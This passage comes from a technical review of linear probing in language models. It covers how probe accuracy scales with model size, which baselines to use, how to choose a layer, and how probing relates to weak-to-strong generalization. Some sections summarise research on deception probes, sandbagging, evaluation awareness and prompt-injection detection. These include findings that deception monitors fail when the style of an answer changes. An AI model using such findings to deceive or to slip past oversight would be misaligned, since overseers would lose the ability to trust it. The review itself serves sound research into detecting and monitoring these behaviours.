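| Most frequent letter | +0.192 | +0.202 | −0.003 |
| Letter at a given position | +0.140 | +0.138 | −0.011 |
| Letter before a given letter | +0.094 | +0.091 | +0.004 |

The growth is significant in all four tasks and about as large within model families as across them, but it doesn't appear in the first quarter of the layers. The absence of early growth is strong evidence that width isn't the explanation, because larger models have wider vectors at every layer.

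Copying from the word's tokens doesn't fully explain the extra signal. In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy for the last letter was 0.257 above the floor at the end of the question and 0.307 above it at the word itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was higher at the end of the question (0.434 above the floor) than at the word (0.344). About 70 percent of the question's effect on this task disappeared when the prompt asked for another property of the same word. Acharya and colleagues can't tell whether the larger models compute something new, combine information from several tokens, or convert existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

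Several other findings disappeared once Acharya and colleagues applied the floor. With three worked examples in the prompt, a probe at the end of the neutral sentence seemed to keep half of the signal for the last letter when measured against always giving the most common answer, but it kept none when measured against the floor. The counting tasks failed because of how they had chosen the words. A letter can only occur three times in a fairly long word, so a word's length alone predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.44, and only 2 of 16 models beat the floor. When they rebuilt the task with words whose length and repeated letters did not predict the count, 14 models beat the floor, but the effect of the question no longer grew significantly with model size.

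They did not run a control with random labels, and they split the training and test sets by word but not by token. A test word can therefore end in the same token as a training word, so some of the information at the word's own tokens may be memorised. That would affect their estimate of what the models store about a word more than it would affect the growth they measured in the late layers.

### A small model on a large model's task

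Jalal-Kamali used a different control for his probe of Llama 3.3 70B. The 100 requests conflicted mildly with the values that developers usually train into models, for example by asking for an unkind message. The 70B model asked for clarification in 42 cases. A probe on its activations, recorded before it had written anything, predicted which cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5.)

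The probe may be reading a decision the model has already made, or it may be detecting that the request is ambiguous, which any competent model represents and which makes a clarifying question more likely. To help separate these explanations, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, which had not produced any of these responses. That probe reached 0.72. Llama 3.2 1B is about 70 times smaller than the original model, and its probe's margin above chance was 60 percent of the larger model's.

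The remaining 0.146 could reflect something specific to the 70B model's behaviour, or the larger model may just represent the same request in more detail, as Jalal-Kamali points out. With 100 requests, the standard errors are about 0.03 for the larger model and 0.045 for the smaller one, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. His choice of layer does not explain the difference, since the 70B model scored at least 0.83 at every layer he probed from 36 to 76.

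When a study compares model sizes on labels derived from a model's behaviour, a useful control is to predict the large model's behaviour from a small model's activations. If this works nearly as well as using the large model's own activations, the probe is mostly picking up information in the prompt.

### Scores near the ceiling

Probe scores can also hide or distort a trend when they are saturated, meaning so close to their maximum that models of different quality get nearly the same score. Acharya and colleagues give an example from the gap between what a probe can read and what the model itself answers. For the last letter, the gap shrank from 0.424 in the three smallest models to 0.013 in the three largest. The probe already scored 0.99 to 1.00 in the largest models, so the model's answers could only catch up. The smaller gap therefore need not mean that larger models get better at using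 what they represent.

One remedy is to compare log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.67, because both double the odds of a correct answer. The correlation between the gap and model size was −0.81 on the ordinary scale but −0.31 on the log-odds scale, where it was no longer significant. Acharya and colleagues had decided in advance to drop the claim if this happened.

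Wu and Wei found that on several public datasets for safety probes, probes on Qwen2.5-7B came close to the maximum score with only 32 labels, often because the words alone give away the answer. They built six harder datasets from *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. One pair has the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same statement with "United States Marine Corps". The wrong answer is always true of somebody else, so it is not unusual in itself.

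They measured each probe by its error, E = 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With a million labels, the error on the truth pairs fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 in Qwen2.5-72B, and the seven models fit a power law:

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22), with N in billions of parameters

Each doubling of model size removes about 14 percent of the remaining error, and each tenfold increase removes about 40 percent. At this rate, the predicted AUROC is 0.85 at 1 billion parameters, 0.91 at 10 billion and 0.946 at 100 billion, so the gain from a tenfold increase shrinks from 0.06 to under 0.04 even though the proportional reduction in error is constant. Some of the plateaus that researchers report at large sizes may therefore come from using a score with a fixed maximum. This does not explain Pythia's plateau on the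 in-context task, which was far below the maximum.

Wu and Wei's trend is less exposed to the problems above than most. They use minimal pairs, which remove most word-level shortcuts. Their main probe reads all the layers at once, so there is no best layer to pick. They tested on 36,000 examples, so the noise in each score is tiny. The power law held for 20 models in five families. When they fitted it to the smaller models in a family, together with the effect of the number of labels, it predicted the error of larger ones to within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases.

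A probe can also score better on factual statements because the model has learned more facts. It can't recover whether Bruce Darnell served in the army if the model never learned it. So error falls both because larger models have learned more facts and because a probe can read those facts more easily. Li and Kim tried to separate the two effects for grammar by comparing the probe with the model's own probabilities.

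### Deception probes under a change of style

Saturation can also make the choice of layer arbitrary, which affects comparisons between model sizes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. The probe read the last token of the answer.

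Kumar then applied the same probes to answers in eight styles, such as those of a pirate or a small child, and to a set of lies told in role-play. All scores in the table are AUROC:

| Model | Layer of the probe | Answers like the training data | Average over eight styles | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 26 | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.572 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 of 34 | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.512 |
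| Gemma 3 12B | 23 of 48 | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.443 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 of 62 | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.460 |

On answers like the training data, the probes were nearly perfect at every model size and nearly every depth, scoring above 0.996 at all layers beyond the first 30 percent. Width hardly mattered, as probes given only the ten main directions of variation in each model still scored between 0.977 and 0.997. When the style changed, the scores fell everywhere, and the 27B model's dropped to chance.

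The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the probes detect deception. Between 29 and 41 percent of the supposedly false answers still contained the correct answer, and the probes did equally well on these. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the instruction to lie rather than whether the model lied.

He also reports that the probe's lead over a classifier that sees only the words grows with model size, from 0.442 to 0.522, and interprets this as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways that differ more from the surface of the text. But the probe's score barely changed. The lead grew because the word classifier's score fell from about 0.56 to about 0.48, which is below chance and so makes the lead look larger than it is.

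Kumar attributes the collapse in the 27B model to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, so that a strong new style overwrites the stylistic differences between honest and false answers that the probe had learned. He retrained the 4B and 27B probes with additional answers in four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 respectively, and he concludes that the fall in robustness with size comes from narrow training data.

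The recovery from 0.485 to 0.983 on the four test styles isn't due only to the varied training data, because Kumar also moved the 27B model's probe from layer 27 to layer 34 for the second experiment. At layer 34, a probe trained without the varied data already scored 0.921 on the same styles, so the varied data added only 0.062. The 4B model's probe without varied data also did better on these styles in the second experiment, scoring 0.92 instead of 0.78, so the two experiments differ in more than the training data.

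Almost every layer separates the original answers nearly perfectly, so they don't indicate which layer will still work when the style changes. Choosing a layer then depends on differences of a thousandth, and the rise and fall from 0.652 to 0.485 may partly reflect which layer happened to be chosen in each model. Kumar's results support neither a gain nor a loss with size, but they do support the narrower finding that varied training data helps, by about 0.06 at both sizes he tested.

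### Readable, but not prominent

A probe's accuracy on new examples, even measured against a proper floor, doesn't show what kind of representation the probe has found. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that a linear probe can read almost anything from a sufficiently rich set of features, even random ones. Unlike random labels, the labels here depend on the input, and with enough random features some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function of the input. The probe therefore also works on new examples, and it works better as the number of features grows.

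In one simulation, a fixed random transformation turned two hidden quantities into 256 numbers, and a small network with random weights processed those numbers. A linear probe on the network's output recovered the two quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, although the network had learned nothing.

To tell the two cases apart, they reverse the probe and predict the activations from the concept:

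R²(reverse) = 1 − (variance of the activations that the concept does not explain) / (total variance of the activations)

If an activation vector has 1,000 independent entries with equal variance, and one of them is exactly the concept, a probe can read the concept perfectly even though the concept explains only 0.001 of the vector's variance. In the simulation, the reverse score was about 0.2 for wide random networks and 0.99 for a network trained, with a penalty on large weights, to output the two quantities.

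They then tested vision models on drawings in which people and animals stood at varying positions. Ordinary probes recovered the positions from DINOv3, a pretrained image model, about 1.4 times as well as from a copy with random weights. The reverse score was about ten times as high for the pretrained model as for the random copy, so pretraining does more than provide a rich set of features. The positions were easier to read from larger models, with the ordinary score rising from 0.855 in the smallest of three DINOv3 models to 0.914 in the largest. But they accounted for a smaller share of the variance, and the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

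Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, so it is unclear how far their result applies to them. The share would also be expected to fall if a larger model represents more things, since any fixed list of factors then takes up less of the total. A concept with a small share can still be important, because, as they note, their measures undervalue factors that lie along directions with little variance, which a model may still use. Still, their result weakens the inference that a concept is more prominent in larger models because a probe reads it better there. Using linear accessibility as a measure of salience depends on that inference.

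Probing a copy of each model with random weights directly checks for the effect of random features. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) does this for readings of single neurons in a code model, and attributes whatever the untrained copy shows to the architecture and the prompts. In a comparison across model sizes, the gap between each trained model and its random copy would show how much of the trend was learned.

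### The scale claims that survive

These objections least affect the finding that probe scores rise during pretraining, because a model's width and number of layers stay fixed. The evidence for a trend with parameter count is best on tests where a surface feature could not have helped, including Wu and Wei's minimal pairs, the transfer of Marks and Tegmark's truth probes from number comparisons to translations, and the in-context task in Pythia. Li and Kim's grammar trend holds up against the objections about width and layers, because they compared every probe with one trained on shuffled labels and read only the final layer. However, their models differ in age and training data as well as size.

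Not every concept gets easier to read in a larger model. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the information a model stores about a word's letters stays about the same, and only the signal that a question brings out grows. Comparing model sizes can't show growth for concepts that small models already represent almost perfectly, such as the instruction to lie in the Gemma data. The rate of growth also differs between model families. In Wu and Wei's fits, doubling the number of parameters removes 24 percent of the error on the truth pairs in Qwen3.5 and 7 percent in Ministral-3.

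## Choosing the layer and the model for a faithful estimate

Many layers of a model can give nearly the same probe accuracy, and a high score can come from surface cues, so accuracy on new examples often can't settle which layer to trust. The choice depends on what the score should be faithful to. There are three reasonable standards:

- *Transfer*: the probe still works on data that differ from its training data, for example in topic, wording or setting.
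- *Influence*: moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's output in the expected way.
- *Learning*: the score predicts how well the model learns the concept from imperfect labels.

Transfer takes the least work to test, because it only needs a second labelled dataset. Influence requires running the model with altered activations. The learning standard matters most for salience, but it takes the most work to test, because each data point requires fine-tuning a student on weak labels.

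### Transfer to other data

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deception probes trained on two simple datasets also worked in realistic settings. One dataset contained instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-play scenarios.

The LessWrong post *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* describes probes trained on each of three deception datasets and tested on the other two, with the model and layer fixed. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468, slightly worse than chance, over the 30 tests on a different dataset. Eleven of those 30 scores were below 0.5, and they must have averaged about 0.41 or less for the mean to be that low, so some of the probes probably ranked honest answers above deceptive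 ones.

In the same post, the AUROC within a dataset rose with model size in the Llama family, from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion. If the probes mostly detect features peculiar to each dataset, this rise may only show that larger models represent those features more clearly, rather than that deception becomes more accessible.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that transfer also depends on the model. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and Spanish–English translations, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. Both sets cover the same facts, so a probe for truth should carry over. A probe that only detects whether a city and a country are closely associated would rank the negated statements the wrong way round. The table gives the number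 of topics on which the probes did better than chance:

| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass, which is a low bar. The table also doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of model age, since the 8-billion-parameter model from the newer family does as well as the 13-billion-parameter model from the older one.

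Bao and colleagues picked one layer per model by how well it separated true from false statements, measured as the variance between the two classes divided by the variance within them. If the class averages lie 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1, this ratio is 4. In all eight models, the chosen layer was between 33% and 41% of the way through the network. In Llama-2-7B the ratio had a clear peak only for translations, so the choice of layer for that model was close to arbitrary.

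The failures of Llama-2-7B might partly reflect the choice of layer. Marks and Tegmark found that, in LLaMA-2-13B, statements about cities and their negations lined up along one direction only in the later layers. A probe from an earlier layer would fail on negations even if a later layer had a direction that worked for both.

A probe can also transfer poorly because of how it was trained. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) started from the 100 main directions of variation in the training data. It repeatedly added the direction that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, but fitted the probe's weights only on the training data. On two of three new datasets, covering insider trading and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test), the resulting probes beat ordinary ones by 0.22 and 0.23 AUROC and came close to probes trained directly on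 the new data. The selection used labels from the new dataset, so it gives an upper limit on transfer, not a usable method. Still, the result means that the activations contained a good shared direction that ordinary training missed. Training on weak labels could miss a good direction in the same way.

In another kind of shift, the model's own answers stop matching the truth. Researchers have trained language models to answer truthfully in some contexts and untruthfully in others, then tested whether probes could recover the truth in the untruthful contexts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs (pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer they contain), recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the gap ran from 0.25 to 0.95, for example, the probe would reach about 0.87. The method recovered 75 percent on questions harder than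 those used to train the probe. This test is closer to weak supervision, where people can reliably label only the easier cases.

### Directions that change the output

The layer where a probe reads a concept best often differs from the layer where changing the activations has the most effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the image regions showing the objects affected the model's answer, although a probe could hardly read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the activations for those regions, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

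Studies of models that process language disagree about whether the best layer for steering (adding a direction to the activations) comes before or after the best layer for reading a concept. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examined omni-modal models, which take several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Steering worked best at a layer before the probe's accuracy levelled off, and the choice of output token became fixed at a layer after that. One model, MiniCPM, was an exception and responded best to steering at a late layer.

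*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found the reverse order for simple factual tasks, such as naming the country that a capital belongs to. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a small neural network trained on layer 15 recovered the correct next token more than 70 percent of the time for all five kinds of task. Steering near the middle of the model had little or no effect, but it worked at layer 22. The logit lens did not pick out the correct token at layers 0 to 15, but it had begun to do so by layer 22.

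Billa proposes logit-lens accuracy as a way to predict where steering will work, and calls it linear accessibility. Unlike a linear probe's accuracy, it needs no training and reflects only information that already points towards the right output token. Across 24 concepts in each of five models, its highest value over the layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. Part of this correlation arises by construction, since every task had a one-token answer and the effect was measured as the change in that token's probability. Steering refusal in a small Llama model worked at the middle layer.

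If steering at a single layer has no effect on behaviour, that does not mean the model does not use the concept, because later layers can apparently undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at layer 9, where its probes were close to their best, and the model's behaviour did not change. The steering changed the activations at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers. When the steering covered a range of layers, the change lasted to the output.

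The probe's direction may also be a poor guide to what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to find the features behind a truth probe. Intervening on the features closest to the probe's direction flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1 percent of cases. Choosing features by both their closeness to that direction and how active they were raised this to 17.6 percent.

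In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on each example and the effect of steering. It estimates that the model needs 88 percent of the signal along the steering direction for the task, and removing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. A direction can therefore be easy to read but impossible to change without affecting other computations that share it.

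A successful intervention is good evidence that the model uses a direction, but a failed one is weak evidence about accessibility, because the failure can come from the layer, the strength of the change or the overlap with other features. Interventions therefore work better for checking a layer that a researcher has chosen for other reasons than for choosing the layer.

### Three layers that pass different tests

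Suppose that a student model has 32 layers and a researcher probes three of them, using correct labels, for three tasks. The tasks are sentiment, the truth of statements, and which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The researcher also fine-tunes the student on weak labels for each task, and it recovers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the performance gap. All numbers in this example are invented:

| Layer | Sentiment (PGR 0.8) | Truth (PGR 0.5) | Preference (PGR 0.1) | Truth probe on shifted data | Effect of truth direction on output |
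|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 26 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

Layer 18 is best by the transfer standard, since its truth probe's performance drops the least on shifted data. Layer 10 is best by the influence standard, since a change to the activations there still passes through most of the model. Layer 26 is best by the learning standard, since it is the only layer where probe accuracy ranks the three tasks in the same order as the student's results.

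Layer 18's probes score 0.95 or 0.96 on every task, so their scores can't predict that the student will learn sentiment easily and preferences hardly at all. Layer 26 has lower scores that differ more between tasks. The layer that gives the fairest picture of what a model represents can therefore be useless for predicting what the model will learn.

If these were real results, they would be weak evidence for choosing layer 26. Three tasks can be ordered in six ways, so a layer whose scores were unrelated to learning would still match the student's order one time in six. With three such layers and independent scores, at least one would match about 42 percent of the time. A study that picks its layer by the learning standard therefore needs many tasks, and it should use some of them to choose the layer and the rest to test the prediction.

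### When correct labels are missing

Researchers who run a weak-to-strong experiment have correct labels and can use some of them to choose a layer. In the situation the experiment stands for, only the weak supervisor's labels are available. Choosing the layer whose predictions best match those labels may favour one where the supervisor's errors are easy to copy. The argument that follows is based on arithmetic, not on experimental results.

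Take a task with two possible answers, and a probe trained on weak labels. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy and s the probe's accuracy on examples that the supervisor gets right. Let c be the share of the supervisor's errors that the probe repeats. Then

agreement with the weak labels = a·s + (1 − a)·c

accuracy on the correct labels = a·s + (1 − a)·(1 − c)

Each repeated error raises agreement and lowers accuracy. Suppose that the supervisor in the example above is right 80 percent of the time about truth. At layer 10 the probe has s = 0.93 and c = 0.75, and at layer 18 it has s = 0.95 and c = 0.30:

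| Layer | Agreement with weak labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.794 |
| 18 | 0.820 | 0.900 |

A researcher who sees only the weak labels would choose layer 10, where the probe is slightly less accurate than the supervisor it learned from. A probe at layer 18 would have been 10 points more accurate than the supervisor.

The problem disappears if the supervisor's errors are random. No probe can predict which new examples the supervisor will get wrong, so the probe is as accurate on those as on the others, and c = 1 − s. Its overall accuracy is s, and its agreement with the weak labels is a·s + (1 − a)·(1 − s), which rises with s whenever a is above one half. Given enough examples, ranking the layers by agreement with the weak labels then gives the same order as ranking them by agreement with correct labels. But a small model's errors are unlikely to be random.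 If it tends to label a statement true when the names in it often occur together, a probe can easily learn the same mistake from a student layer that represents such associations clearly.

One way around the problem is to choose the layer on other tasks for which correct labels exist. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does this for two problems, recognising false answers to questions and recognising wrong steps in mathematical reasoning. For the first, it has six question-answering datasets and treats each in turn as the target without using its labels to choose the layer:

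1. Split the questions of each of the other five datasets into 70 percent for fitting and 30 percent for validation.
2. At every candidate layer, compute the difference between the class averages on the fitting part.
3. Score that direction on the validation part of the same dataset.
4. Average the five scores at each layer and take the layer with the highest average.

The method assumes that a good layer for the other tasks is also good for the target. This is plausible for six question-answering datasets. It is riskier when the target is harder than the labeled tasks, as it would be with a model more capable than its supervisors, because harder concepts can become readable in later layers. A layer chosen on a sentiment task might be too early for a task that takes several steps of reasoning.

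Measures that need no labels, such as those of Skean and colleagues, would avoid this assumption, but the evidence that they find the best layer is weak.

### Reading every layer at once

A probe that reads all the layers together removes the need to choose one, and for remaining answer length it also beat every single layer, as Merzouk and colleagues found. The best evidence on how this changes with model size and with the number of labels comes from Wu and Wei, who ran two kinds of probe on the same models:

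- The *last-token probe* is a logistic regression on the last token's activation at one layer. On Qwen2.5-7B it has 3,584 weights.
- The *all-layer probe* reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. On the same model it has 100,352 weights.

The last-token probe does better with few labels because it has far fewer weights to estimate, but the all-layer probe overtakes it as labels increase. Wu and Wei fitted their scaling laws to the truth pairs on the Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters and predicted that, at 32 billion, the all-layer probe would overtake at about 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at about 9,100. With a million labels, the predicted errors were 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the last-token probe.

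Combining layers thus gives a modest gain on this task, and some of that gain may come from the extra tokens the all-layer probe reads. A study with a few hundred labels would do better with a single layer. An all-layer probe estimates whether the concept is readable anywhere in the model, which suits a comparison between model sizes. It does not show where the concept is readable, so it does not help explain which layers fine-tuning has to change.

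Wu and Wei's error curves also show that the number of labels changes how models of different sizes compare. In their fit, the number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the lowest reachable error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs half as many. With only a few hundred labels, the small model's probe is further from its lowest reachable error than the large model's, so a comparison mixes differences in that limit with differences in how close each probe is to it. A fair comparison uses enough labels for the curves to level off, or reports scores at several label counts.

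### Which model to probe

The student's accessibility can be very different from that of a close relative. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed open models for signs that they can recognise when they are being tested, using part of a public benchmark of situational awareness. The Gemma 3 models, in their base versions and after instruction tuning, gave the following best layers and AUROC scores:

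| Parameters | Base: best layer | Base: AUROC | Instruction-tuned: best layer | Instruction-tuned: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 | 0.761 | 11 | 0.680 |
| 4 billion | 32 | 0.773 | 13 | 0.755 |
| 12 billion | 46 | 0.696 | 16 | 0.810 |

In the base models, the best score hardly changes from 1 to 4 billion parameters and then drops, while in the instruction-tuned models it rises with each increase in size. The best layer is at or near the end in the two larger base models, but in the first half after instruction tuning. Probing the instruction-tuned models to learn about students that start from the base models would therefore give the wrong trend and the wrong layer.

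Some of these differences may be noise. The average AUROC over all layers was close to chance in these six models, between 0.46 and 0.56, and choosing the best of 25 to 47 layers will overstate how good that layer is.

A different model can still be useful for ranking concepts. Billa found that logit-lens accuracy in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted how well steering would work for each concept in Llama-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. If the same held for probes, researchers could use a small model to screen a long list of tasks for those that a large student is likely to represent clearly. They couldn't use the ranking to measure how accessibility grows with size, because it doesn't show how accessible the concepts are in the larger model.

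### A procedure for estimating accessibility

The following steps suit a study that compares how accessible a concept is across students of different sizes. They mainly target the transfer standard, because a researcher can meet it without fine-tuning a student.

1. Probe the student itself, in the exact version that will train on the weak labels and before that training begins. The Gemma 3 results above are a reason not to substitute an instruction-tuned version for a base model. Jalal-Kamali's control is a reason not to substitute a smaller model either.

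2. Score every layer at the same token position and report the whole curve. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had read hidden instructions planted by an attacker. Across eight models, the best layer came at different depths, and some models had a broad plateau while others had a narrow one. A single number from the best layer would hide that difference. The paper itself reports the layer with the highest score on the test data, but it says plainly that this measures the strongest signal and not what a chosen layer would achieve. For practical use it recommends fixing the layer on a small, separate set of labelled examples.

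3. Choose the layer on data that play no part in the final score. Skipping this step cost little in Acharya and colleagues' tests on language models, but *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, found a cost of 0.034 on average and up to 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the last one only because the researchers had picked it on the test data. A genuine advantage remained in 11. Cross-validation on the training data is one way to do this without giving up many examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the training data into five parts, keeps matched pairs of examples in the same part, and takes the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC. If the data have no correct labels, the layer has to come from other tasks, with the risks described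 above.

4. Subtract a floor. The controls should include both a classifier that sees only the words and a copy of the model with random weights. Bao and colleagues trained probes on animal statements in Llama-3.1-8B and got an AUROC of 1.0, but between 0.50 and 0.58 when the weights were random, so pretraining was responsible for nearly all of that score. The largest advantage of an intermediate layer in the study of brain recordings, 0.202, also appeared in the copy with random weights, and so had nothing to do with pretraining. Very early readability is another warning. Kumar's deception probes, which seem to read the instruction to lie, already scored above 0.98 within the first 15 to 20 percent of the layers. He therefore excluded the first 30 percent of the layers when choosing the best one, although this does not remove the problem if later layers keep the same information.

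5. Test the chosen probe on shifted data, and report that score next to the ordinary one. The deception probes that did no better than chance on other datasets are the clearest reason. The shift should break whatever shortcut is most likely, such as negation for truth, a new style for deception or new words for sentiment. A low score on shifted data doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, since the probe may have missed a direction that transfers. Training on several kinds of data at once is a cheap way to reduce this risk.

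6. Compare sizes within one family. At the rates that Wu and Wei measured on the truth pairs, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters would leave 44 percent of the error in Qwen3.5 and 80 percent in Ministral-3. A line through small models from one family and large models from another could have almost any slope. Within a family, their power law was within 0.018 of every model, and a law fitted to the smaller models predicted the next larger one to within 0.05 in 97 percent of cases. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit did worse, with 54 percent of its predictions within 0.02, compared with 72 percent for the law.

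## The case that accessibility explains why larger students do better

The accessibility explanation is that concepts are easier to read from larger models, and that a student learns a concept better from faulty labels when the concept is already easy to read from its activations. The evidence on scale supports the first claim for some concepts, such as grammaticality and the truth of simple statements. Testing the second claim requires experiments that measure both how accessible a concept is and how much the student gains.

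### How the gains changed with student size

Burns and colleagues took their students from one family of models with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. PGR changed with student size in a different way in each of their three settings:

| Setting | What the student learns | PGR as students get larger | Typical PGR |
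|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | To answer yes/no questions, for example about sentiment | Rises | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | To write the best next move | Falls | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when supervisor and student are close in size |
| Reward modelling | To predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Roughly constant | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

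A larger student can do better without any change in PGR, because

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + PGR × (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

With a supervisor at 60 percent accuracy and PGR fixed at 0.5, raising the ceiling from 70 to 90 percent raises the student's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent. Larger models usually have higher ceilings, so some of their improvement is expected even at constant PGR. The rise in PGR on the language tasks still needs an explanation, and a good one should also fit the settings where PGR did not rise.

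The chess results are the hardest for accessibility to explain. The pretraining data included games by players rated at least 1800. Larger models found the best move more often without any fine-tuning, but as students they recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. In some cases, a student with a much weaker supervisor did worse than it had before fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues raised PGR on chess by training models in sequence. The small supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, that model labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest student. The gain was greatest for the largest students. These students started with the same pretrained activations with or without the intermediate models, so accessibility before training cannot be the only thing that determines PGR.

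A defender could reply that accessibility doesn't apply to chess, because the best move differs from puzzle to puzzle and no single direction can represent it, as one can for sentiment. But reward modelling has two possible answers, like the language tasks, and PGR there is low at every student size. Accessibility can explain this only if human preferences are hard to read from students of all sizes. Burns and colleagues reported probe scores only for some of the language tasks, so their results do not show whether this is true.

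### Measuring and raising salience

For those language tasks, they compared probes on the student's final layer with fine-tuning of the whole model. The accuracies are averages over the tasks:

| Training | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, correct labels | 72 |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82 |

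The probe on the pretrained model falls 10 points short of fine-tuning, so the final layer does not represent the best solution to most of these tasks completely linearly. A probe on a middle layer might have come closer. Either way, a student that starts at 72 still has something to learn about how to represent the task.

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60 percent of this gap, even though the labels contained the supervisor's errors. The probe after this training was also clearly more accurate than the student's own answers, so the weak labels had improved the student's activations more than its output showed. Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then eliciting it with a probe. The second step would still have to work without correct labels, whereas the probe that scored 78 was trained on them.

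The increase from 72 to 78 is good evidence that weak training can make a concept more accessible, but weaker evidence that accessibility *before* training determines how much a student gains. These averages do not show whether the tasks with the best probe scores also had the highest PGR, or whether both rose together with student size.

Burns and colleagues came closer to testing this in a version of the experiment where they froze all the weights of the supervisor and the student and trained only linear classifiers on top. The student could then use only what was already linearly readable in its final activations. Fine-tuning gave better results, but the trends across model sizes were similar on the language tasks they tried. Pretrained features alone can therefore produce gains over a weak supervisor.

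They also did this with images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time. The students were linear classifiers on the frozen activations of two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels:

| Student | Probe with correct labels (strong ceiling) | Probe with AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 0.58 |
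| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9 | 64.2 | 0.42 |

Here the strong ceiling and linear accessibility are the same quantity, the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels. The classes were 11.2 points more accessible in the ViT-B/8 model. Its student was 3.5 points more accurate than the other model's student but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Two models with different architectures can't establish a trend, but they show that higher accessibility can come with both better accuracy and lower PGR.

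Prompting is another way to measure how easily a model's knowledge can be drawn out. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Accuracy was poor for most model sizes but improved sharply in the largest, where it came close to that of fine-tuning on many tasks. With weak labels in the prompt, the largest students did as well as or better than students given ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. This fits the idea that large models need less help to use what they have learned. But Burns and colleagues warn that the pretraining text may have contained similar questions, which they think helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

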